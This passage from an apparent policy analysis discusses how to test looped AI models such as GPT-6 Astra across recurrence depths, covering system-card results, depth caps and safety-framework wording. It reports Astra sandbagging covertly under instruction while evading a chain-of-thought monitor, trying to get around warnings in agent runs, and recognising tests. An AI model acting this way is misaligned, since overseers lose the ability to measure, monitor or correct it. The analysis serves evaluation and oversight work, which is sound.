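This gives a maximum of four loops if one pass is half as deep as GPT-4, and three if it is two-thirds as deep. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the assumption.

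The limit on loops would be much higher if only a few layers repeated. As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers, and a new model had ten layers before the loop, four inside it and ten after it. With r loops, the new model's effective depth would be 20 + 4r, so it could run 45 loops and still be only twice as deep as GPT-4. A limit on depth therefore doesn't determine the number of loops unless the layer counts are also known.

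Pachocki also did not make clear whether he counted depth for one token or for a whole answer. The two can differ greatly if Astra's loops share a cache. He described the models as they are now, so his statement applies most closely to deployed depth. He did not give the range of loop counts used in training, or say how far someone with the weights could raise the count.

### The settings in OpenAI's capability tests

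OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the company's main safety results. Its text doesn't mention recurrence or loop count, but it describes many other settings, including reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Cybersecurity test | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine) | Five attempts per flaw, several levels of reasoning effort | 100%, even at the lowest effort tested |
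| SRE-Bench (262 programs to reverse-engineer) | Up to four attempts | 99.2% solved |
| ExploitGym (869 known flaws) | A cap on tokens but no time limit | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and with fewer tokens |
| A widely used web browser | "Ultra" effort, web access, up to 64 subagents | A working attack after 29 hours, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release |
| A hardened operating system | The same | A working attack within 12 hours |

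In the last two tests, experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. These tests seriously attempted to elicit Astra's capabilities, and its successes show what it can do at whatever loop count it was running. The ExploitBench score is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one it recalled.

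OpenAI has not said publicly whether higher reasoning effort also means more loops. If higher effort only makes the chain of thought longer, all of these tests may have run at one depth. If it also adds loops, OpenAI has already varied depth to some extent, but readers can't separate the effect of depth from that of longer reasoning.

In biology, OpenAI adjusts for refusals by counting them as correct answers. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. For its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities, the company also used a version of Astra that does not refuse. Both methods help distinguish unwillingness from inability, but neither would reveal an ability that appears only with more loops.

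OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. It says that other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more capability, but it doesn't list loop count among these factors.

The company has shown that it can repeat safety tests at different values of a product setting. On 29 September it added results for "dots", persistent agents that run on Astra with a time budget. It repeated several alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to one year. In one test, the share of runs in which Astra tried to get around a warning fell only from 17.2% to 15.0%. Tests of recurrence depth could use the same design, varying loop count instead of time.

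### What outside testers could control

Outside organizations also tested Astra before release, and OpenAI describes their access in varying detail. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received a pre-release version and one trained not to refuse, and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off. Irregular ran three sets of hacking tests in isolated environments. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, had a near-final version for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo reports results at two levels of reasoning effort.

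AISI ran simulated hacking challenges to see whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. It also tested how easy Astra's reasoning is to monitor, but could not complete the monitoring tests in which the model acts as an agent. Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs.

None of these descriptions mentions a tester choosing or recording the loop count. The testers may have had access that OpenAI did not describe, but the published results can't show how Astra's abilities change with the loop count.

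### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could sandbag without detection. It told the model to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then checked the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging.

When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of the questions that Astra failed on purpose. Under the same instructions, it caught nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 50 software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures, and the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught about 2%.

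Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show what it can do, not what it tends to do. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor without asking it to avoid detection, the monitor did about as well on WMDP as when Astra didn't know it was being monitored. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

Sandbagging could distort a depth sweep as well as a single score. Let C(r) be the share of tasks a model can do at r loops, and h(r) the share of those that it fails on purpose. The measured score is

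S(r) = C(r) × (1 − h(r))

On WMDP, h was about 19%. Suppose a model can do 40% of a set of tasks at two loops and 60% at four, but deliberately fails a third of the tasks it can do at four. It would score 40% at both depths, so an evaluator would see a plateau. A sweep across depths would give the right maximum only if the model made an honest effort at its most capable depth.

A model might also sandbag more at greater depths, if extra computation helps it recognize a test. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at the second-highest effort level Apollo used and 51% at the highest. Extra loops could also make a model more likely to recognize a test, without leaving any record in the text, though nobody has published a test of this.

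Sandbagging can't explain strong results, because a model can't fake breaking into a browser. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is therefore sound evidence of danger. Its conclusions that Astra falls below "Critical" in biology and below "High" in AI self-improvement depend more on weak results, which sandbagging could produce. In one biology test, for example, models predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, and lower scores are better. Astra scored 13.1, worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.4, and both missed the threshold of 9.4. Astra may simply be worse at this task, and OpenAI does not suggest that it sandbagged. But even if the company's monitors found no sign of sandbagging, that would not be enough to rule it out.

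Evaluators can run harmless tasks matched to the hazardous ones at each depth. If scores rise with depth on the harmless tasks but stay flat or fall on the hazardous ones, the model may be refusing or sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on a few good examples would be a further check, since this recovered most of the hidden ability in several tests on password-locked models.

### Whether recurrence made Astra harder to monitor

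Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Much of the difference comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty. But when OpenAI compares chains of similar length, Astra's still reveal less at most lengths. The gap narrows for longer chains but remains in some tests. Astra is also better at following instructions about how its reasoning should look. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

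AISI's measurements of reasoning without a chain of thought give more direct evidence about hidden computation. Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems was 30.9 minutes in a single forward pass, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if similar problems were in the training data.

More loops could produce all of this. Dory and Koi-4B both write fewer tokens when they loop more, and extra depth lets a model do more computation before it answers. But a larger model or better training could also produce these results. Raschka argues that moving from a smaller to a larger model in OpenAI's range would have the same effect.

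OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control increased sharply during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training contributed a lot. Pachocki also attributes the broader decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture. But OpenAI does not say what caused the jump in what Astra can do without a chain of thought.

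A comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for both models, but GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about its reasoning only 23% of the time. The difference could come from size, architecture or the amount of training.

No published result shows that recurrence caused the decline in monitorability. OpenAI could learn more about this by running Astra with fewer loops and repeating AISI's test, but a large drop in performance would be hard to interpret because a model can also do badly at depths rarely used in training. A similar model trained without loops would be a fairer comparison, but much more expensive.

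### Could OpenAI raise the loop count later?

Many critics were less worried about Astra than about its successors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now but could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra would perform better at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether its design makes it natural to add far more in a future model. His colleague Buck Shlegeris was among those who feared a race towards more recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

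Looping makes depth easier to add. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that making an ordinary model deeper slows its training, and that nobody can add depth afterwards. With a looped model, a company can do most of the training at a low loop count and then try a higher one.

The pseudonymous commentator "thebes" argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may even be slightly easier, because repeated weights limit what the model can compute. The argument is a good answer to the claim that looping is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's worry that the 32-layer model might later loop 20 times.

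A better reply to Greenblatt is that large loop counts may not be worthwhile, since most developers after Huginn have settled on far fewer loops. The post also cites experiments by Fu and colleagues in which simple looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a more stable design could train with up to 12. An AI wrote that part of the post, summarizing papers that the post's author had mostly not read, so it deserves some caution. Greenblatt says he would be much less concerned if extra loops brought little benefit.

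Some small models get worse when run past their trained depth and others don't, so we can't infer from them how Astra would behave. Its behavior depends partly on the loop counts OpenAI used in training, and further training could change it.

People also disagree about how much hidden depth would be dangerous. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, has suggested a limit of 100,000 sequential operations between pieces of readable text. By his count, GPT-3 uses about 400, so it could loop 250 times before reaching the limit. Geoffrey Irving considers such limits far too loose. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, he argues that a depth cap gives real protection only if it is very low, and calls a cap in the hundreds "a fake bound".

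The post's author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a reliable way around its monitors, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. If Astra reaches twice GPT-4's depth with four loops of its whole stack, it would need 20 loops to reach 10 times GPT-4's depth and 40 to reach 20 times. Huginn can run that many loops, but there is no public evidence that a model of Astra's size could use them well.

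## Which depths must be tested before a model is released?

The most important depths to test before release are those that someone who might cause harm could choose, so they depend on who controls the loop count. The table covers four common cases. Its requirements are inferred from what each kind of user could do, and no law or company policy sets them.

| Who controls the loop count | Depth to cover | Fine-tuning |
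|---|---|---|
| The company, which serves the model at one fixed count | Deployed depth for the product, available depth for decisions about security | Only if customers can fine-tune, or to judge what a thief could do |
| Customers, through an effort setting | Every setting on offer, plus available depth for decisions about security | As above |
| The developer's own staff | The highest count that staff or AI agents can start | Yes |
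| Anyone, because the weights are public or stolen | Available depth | Yes |

### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model with a fixed loop count can use only the deployed depth, so evaluators can limit their tests of the product to that depth. If the model can exit early, evaluators should also test it with every token forced to run the maximum permitted number of loops, because a customer might write prompts that keep the model looping longer than usual.

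The company also needs capability results to decide how well to protect the weights. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" biological capabilities needs both safeguards against misuse and stronger security. Decisions about safeguards and security can require tests at different depths. Suppose a company limits customers to two loops, where the model falls just short of helping a novice make a biological weapon, but the model can give that help at six loops. Someone who stole the weights could run the model at six loops, so a company that tested only at two would underestimate how much security the weights need.

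If customers can choose an effort level that changes the loop count, evaluators should test every level. The model may not be most capable at the highest level, and Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro refused fewer harmful requests at lower loop counts. Evaluators should also record which tasks the model solves at each level, because customers can switch levels between attempts. A company can reduce the amount of testing by offering fewer levels.

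If the developer offers a fine-tuning service, the evaluator should also train a copy of the model through it, as a customer would, and test that copy at every available depth, because training at one depth can improve results at another.

### Use inside the company

The developer's researchers can usually run a model at any loop count long before customers see it, so a test just before public release comes too late to cover their use. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can find dangerous capabilities before release. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before the release began, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and the attack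 by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen safeguards at all stages of training.

An internal test should cover the highest loop count that staff can run without special permission. It should also assume that the model may be fine-tuned, since developers do this routinely. AI agents need particular attention because an agent that runs experiments on the company's computers might be able to start a copy of itself with more loops, although there is no public report of this happening. Checking whether the agent has permission to change the loop count would take much less work than testing what it could do with the extra loops.

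Company policies cover internal use to different degrees. OpenAI's policy covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), regular risk reports cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analyzed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, but extends safeguards for automated AI research to high-risk internal use.

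### Open and stolen weights

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the company's filters or loop limits. Testing before release must therefore cover the range of depths available to users, assume that users will fine-tune the model, and use a version that doesn't refuse requests.

Testing of an open-weight model also has to allow for cheaper computing, because the developer can't recall the weights. If the price of computation halved, 65 loops of Huginn would cost what 32 cost now. A developer who expects people to use a model for several years should therefore test it at greater depths than are affordable on the release date.

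A thief may have more money than a typical downloader of a published model, but may lack the developer's software for running it. This would probably only delay a skilled group, so the test should still assume that the thief has full control over the loop count. The developer needs the results before any theft, because afterwards it must quickly work out what the thief can do.

Ordinary models aren't entirely exempt, because further training can turn them into looped ones. But this takes far more work than changing a loop count, so a developer could reasonably treat it as one way an attacker might use a fine-tuning budget.

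### A depth cap as a safeguard

A company can limit hidden computation by programming its servers to refuse any loop count above a cap. This could support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, among the common types. With a cap, the developer only has to defend that claim for the depths users can reach. The argument needs four premises:

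1. With good elicitation, the model fails the dangerous tasks at every loop count up to the cap.
2. No user can run more loops than the cap allows.
3. The results also cover any hidden computation that the cache or a carried-over state passes from one token to the next.
4. The weights stay under the company's control.

A depth sweep tests only the first premise. The others depend on software and security, and the argument collapses if any of them fails.

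A low cap on recurrence depth is weak evidence of safety by itself, because a model can do a lot through written reasoning and tools. Astra, which attacked a web browser, is an example if its hidden computation is as limited as OpenAI's chief scientist says. A cap limits how much a model can reason without writing anything down, but experts disagree about how low it must be to give real protection.

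An outside auditor could check a cap on loops by inspecting the server software and sampling logs of how many loops were run for each token. Without such access, the auditor could send fixed prompts to the public service and compare the answers with references from each depth. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's answers often changed between two loops and four, so the auditor could distinguish those depths with a modest set of prompts. But loops after the fourth changed almost nothing, so this method might not reveal that a company had raised the count from four to six. A company could also run fewer loops for the auditor than for other users.

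Without an outside check, the public has to trust the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, raises the same concern about Anthropic's risk reports, which still rely largely on self-reporting.

The cap is part of the server software, so it stops working when the weights leave the company. Whoever has the weights can usually remove it by editing one number, while removing refusals takes at least some technical work. A design with separate parameters for every loop is only slightly harder to run past the cap, because an operator can copy the parameters, as UpLoop's developers did. After a theft, the company has to rely on its results at available depth instead of the cap.

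### What current rules require

The company policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind affect how these developers test their models, as does the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). The passages on elicitation and inference compute (the computation a model uses while running) in these documents do not mention internal loops.

| Text | Operative words | Coverage of loops |
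|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "highest-capability tier of system settings" | Implied, if loop count is a system setting |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No specific rule on elicitation or inference compute | Only through a general promise to investigate risks |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | Implied, since loops use inference compute |
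| European Commission (July 2025) | "the computing resources available at inference" | Implied, for the same reason |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering the four cases above. It aims to measure what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, uses a version that rarely refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do before releasing weights. The word "tier" is a weak point because it suggests product settings, so an evaluator could run the highest tier and miss a loop count at which the model scores better, or one available only to someone who stole the weights. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

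Google DeepMind aims to assess the systems people "will likely" build with its model. A developer could argue that nobody is likely to run a four-loop model at 16 loops. But Google DeepMind also concludes that tests should be conservative, because others may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than it does in testing.

The European wording comes closer to covering available depth, since it refers to available resources, not only those in use, and also mentions system architecture. It covers both only "as reasonably foreseeable" and doesn't specify whose resources count. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

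Anthropic's rules used to be more specific. Its first policy, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

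Specific rules don't guarantee good elicitation either. In the 2024 entry of its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Evaluators could overlook a loop count even more easily, since it doesn't show in the transcript.

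Vague wording makes a safety framework harder to enforce. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle internal deployment, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. If a framework only commits a company to using "appropriate" inference compute, it would be hard to prove that the company had failed to do so.

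Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, partly because companies often used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. The study covered older versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies. It scored written commitments, so a company may test more thoroughly than its framework requires.

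### When to test again

Some earlier policies set numerical triggers for new tests. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of improvements after training. Effective compute combines training computation with progress in algorithms, so raising a finished model's loop count does not change it.

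Google DeepMind now checks for major changes in capability after post-training runs, but raising a loop cap doesn't require a training run. Its criteria for a full reassessment include new capabilities or a material increase in performance, but the company might not discover either until it tested the new depth. OpenAI's rule would fit better because it covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features.

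Triggers based on settings would avoid this problem, because a company knows when it changes a setting. The triggers below are proposals, and none of the policies discussed here contains them in this form.

| Proposed trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A loop cap above the greatest tested depth | Capabilities and refusals at the new depths |
| A new exit rule or threshold | Capabilities and refusals with the rule switched on |
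| Training at greater depth, or on answers from deeper runs | All depths, including shallow ones |
| A new way of sharing the cache or carrying state between tokens | Capabilities and refusals at the depths in use, and the opaque serial depth |
| A fine-tuning service for customers | Fine-tuned copies at every depth on offer |
| A plan to publish the weights | Available depth, with fine-tuning |
| A large fall in the cost of running the model | Depths that have become affordable to an attacker |

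The first trigger gives developers a reason to test at high depths from the start. If a company serves a model at two loops but has already tested it up to eight, it can raise the cap to four without repeating the capability tests, as long as the weights and other settings are the same. It would still need to check that its filters and refusals work at four loops.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, could create a gap in the third trigger. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models it distills from one that has not reached "High", unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. If the company rated the original model at two loops but ran it at eight to generate the training answers, the rating would be weak evidence about the new model. Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose whether and how they use models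 with high opaque serial depth in distillation.

### Reporting hidden depth

An outside evaluator can't choose sensible depths without knowing something about the architecture. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* called on companies to publish externally verified reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage and outside researchers need to keep up with new architectures.

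Each report would ideally give the greatest depth among models with significant use, and the depth of models that staff use widely. Companies would publish their calculation method and apply it to open models too, so they could express their own depths as multiples of an open model's depth. The outside verifier would not have to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough.

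Redwood also proposes measuring how well models perform without a chain of thought. A company would compare the gain in this ability with the gain in overall ability, measuring both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For example, suppose overall scores have usually risen two points for every point gained without a chain of thought. If a new architecture adds six points without a chain of thought but only four overall, it has probably made hidden reasoning unusually strong. The company could repeat this comparison at several loop counts for a looped model.

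The proposal would also have companies share evidence about how well people can monitor their models, which outside experts would review while running their own experiments. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design significantly increases opaque serial depth. Companies would also publish how they weigh performance against monitorability, and how much of their research computing and staff goes into designs that could allow much more hidden reasoning.

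Evaluators would learn from these reports how much hidden computation a design allows, but not whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. The headline figure also covers only the depths in use, so a company that ran a looped model at two loops could report a low number even if the model worked well at 20. For release tests, companies should also report the loop counts used in training and the highest count their software accepts.

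The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps. This preference would last until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal state as they now learn from its written reasoning.

A model that loops only a few times doesn't necessarily conflict with this advice, because it may be no deeper than an ordinary one. The Forum sets no numerical limit and describes several of its recommendations as considerations among many others. A developer who found that extra loops greatly improved performance could therefore argue that all else was not equal.

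### Objections

Most releases don't need a full sweep of depths with fine-tuning. A company with a fixed-depth hosted model can run the full test at that depth and try only the hardest tasks at greater depths. Some developers may object that testing more depths is too expensive and takes up scarce expert time. More frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic moved from a three-month to a six-month schedule in 2024 because its teams were rushing evaluations instead of improving them. Small developers who publish weights have a stronger objection, since they need the broadest test and have the least money. They could start with harmless tasks that need similar skills, and skip most of the hazardous tests if the model fails badly at every depth, even after fine-tuning.

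Companies may also want to keep their architecture secret, because a loop count could help competitors copy it. Redwood's proposal would let them remove trade secrets and report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. Anthropic already plans for outside reviewers who may not disclose architecture but can otherwise publish their concerns. Even a rough multiple gives competitors some information, but OpenAI's chief scientist has already given one for Astra. The results for each depth are more sensitive, because they could show attackers which setting to use. Companies should give those results to auditors and publish only a summary.

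The third objection is that tests at 100 loops exaggerate the danger, because no real attacker would fine-tune a model and run it at that depth. This is often true of a hosted model, whose customers can't fine-tune it or change its depth unless the company lets them. For open weights, the evaluator should set a budget for each kind of attacker and report separate results for typical users and well-funded groups. If a dangerous ability appears only at a cost no plausible attacker could afford, the developer can say so and release the model. It should still keep the result, because a fall in computing prices could make that depth affordable to an attacker.
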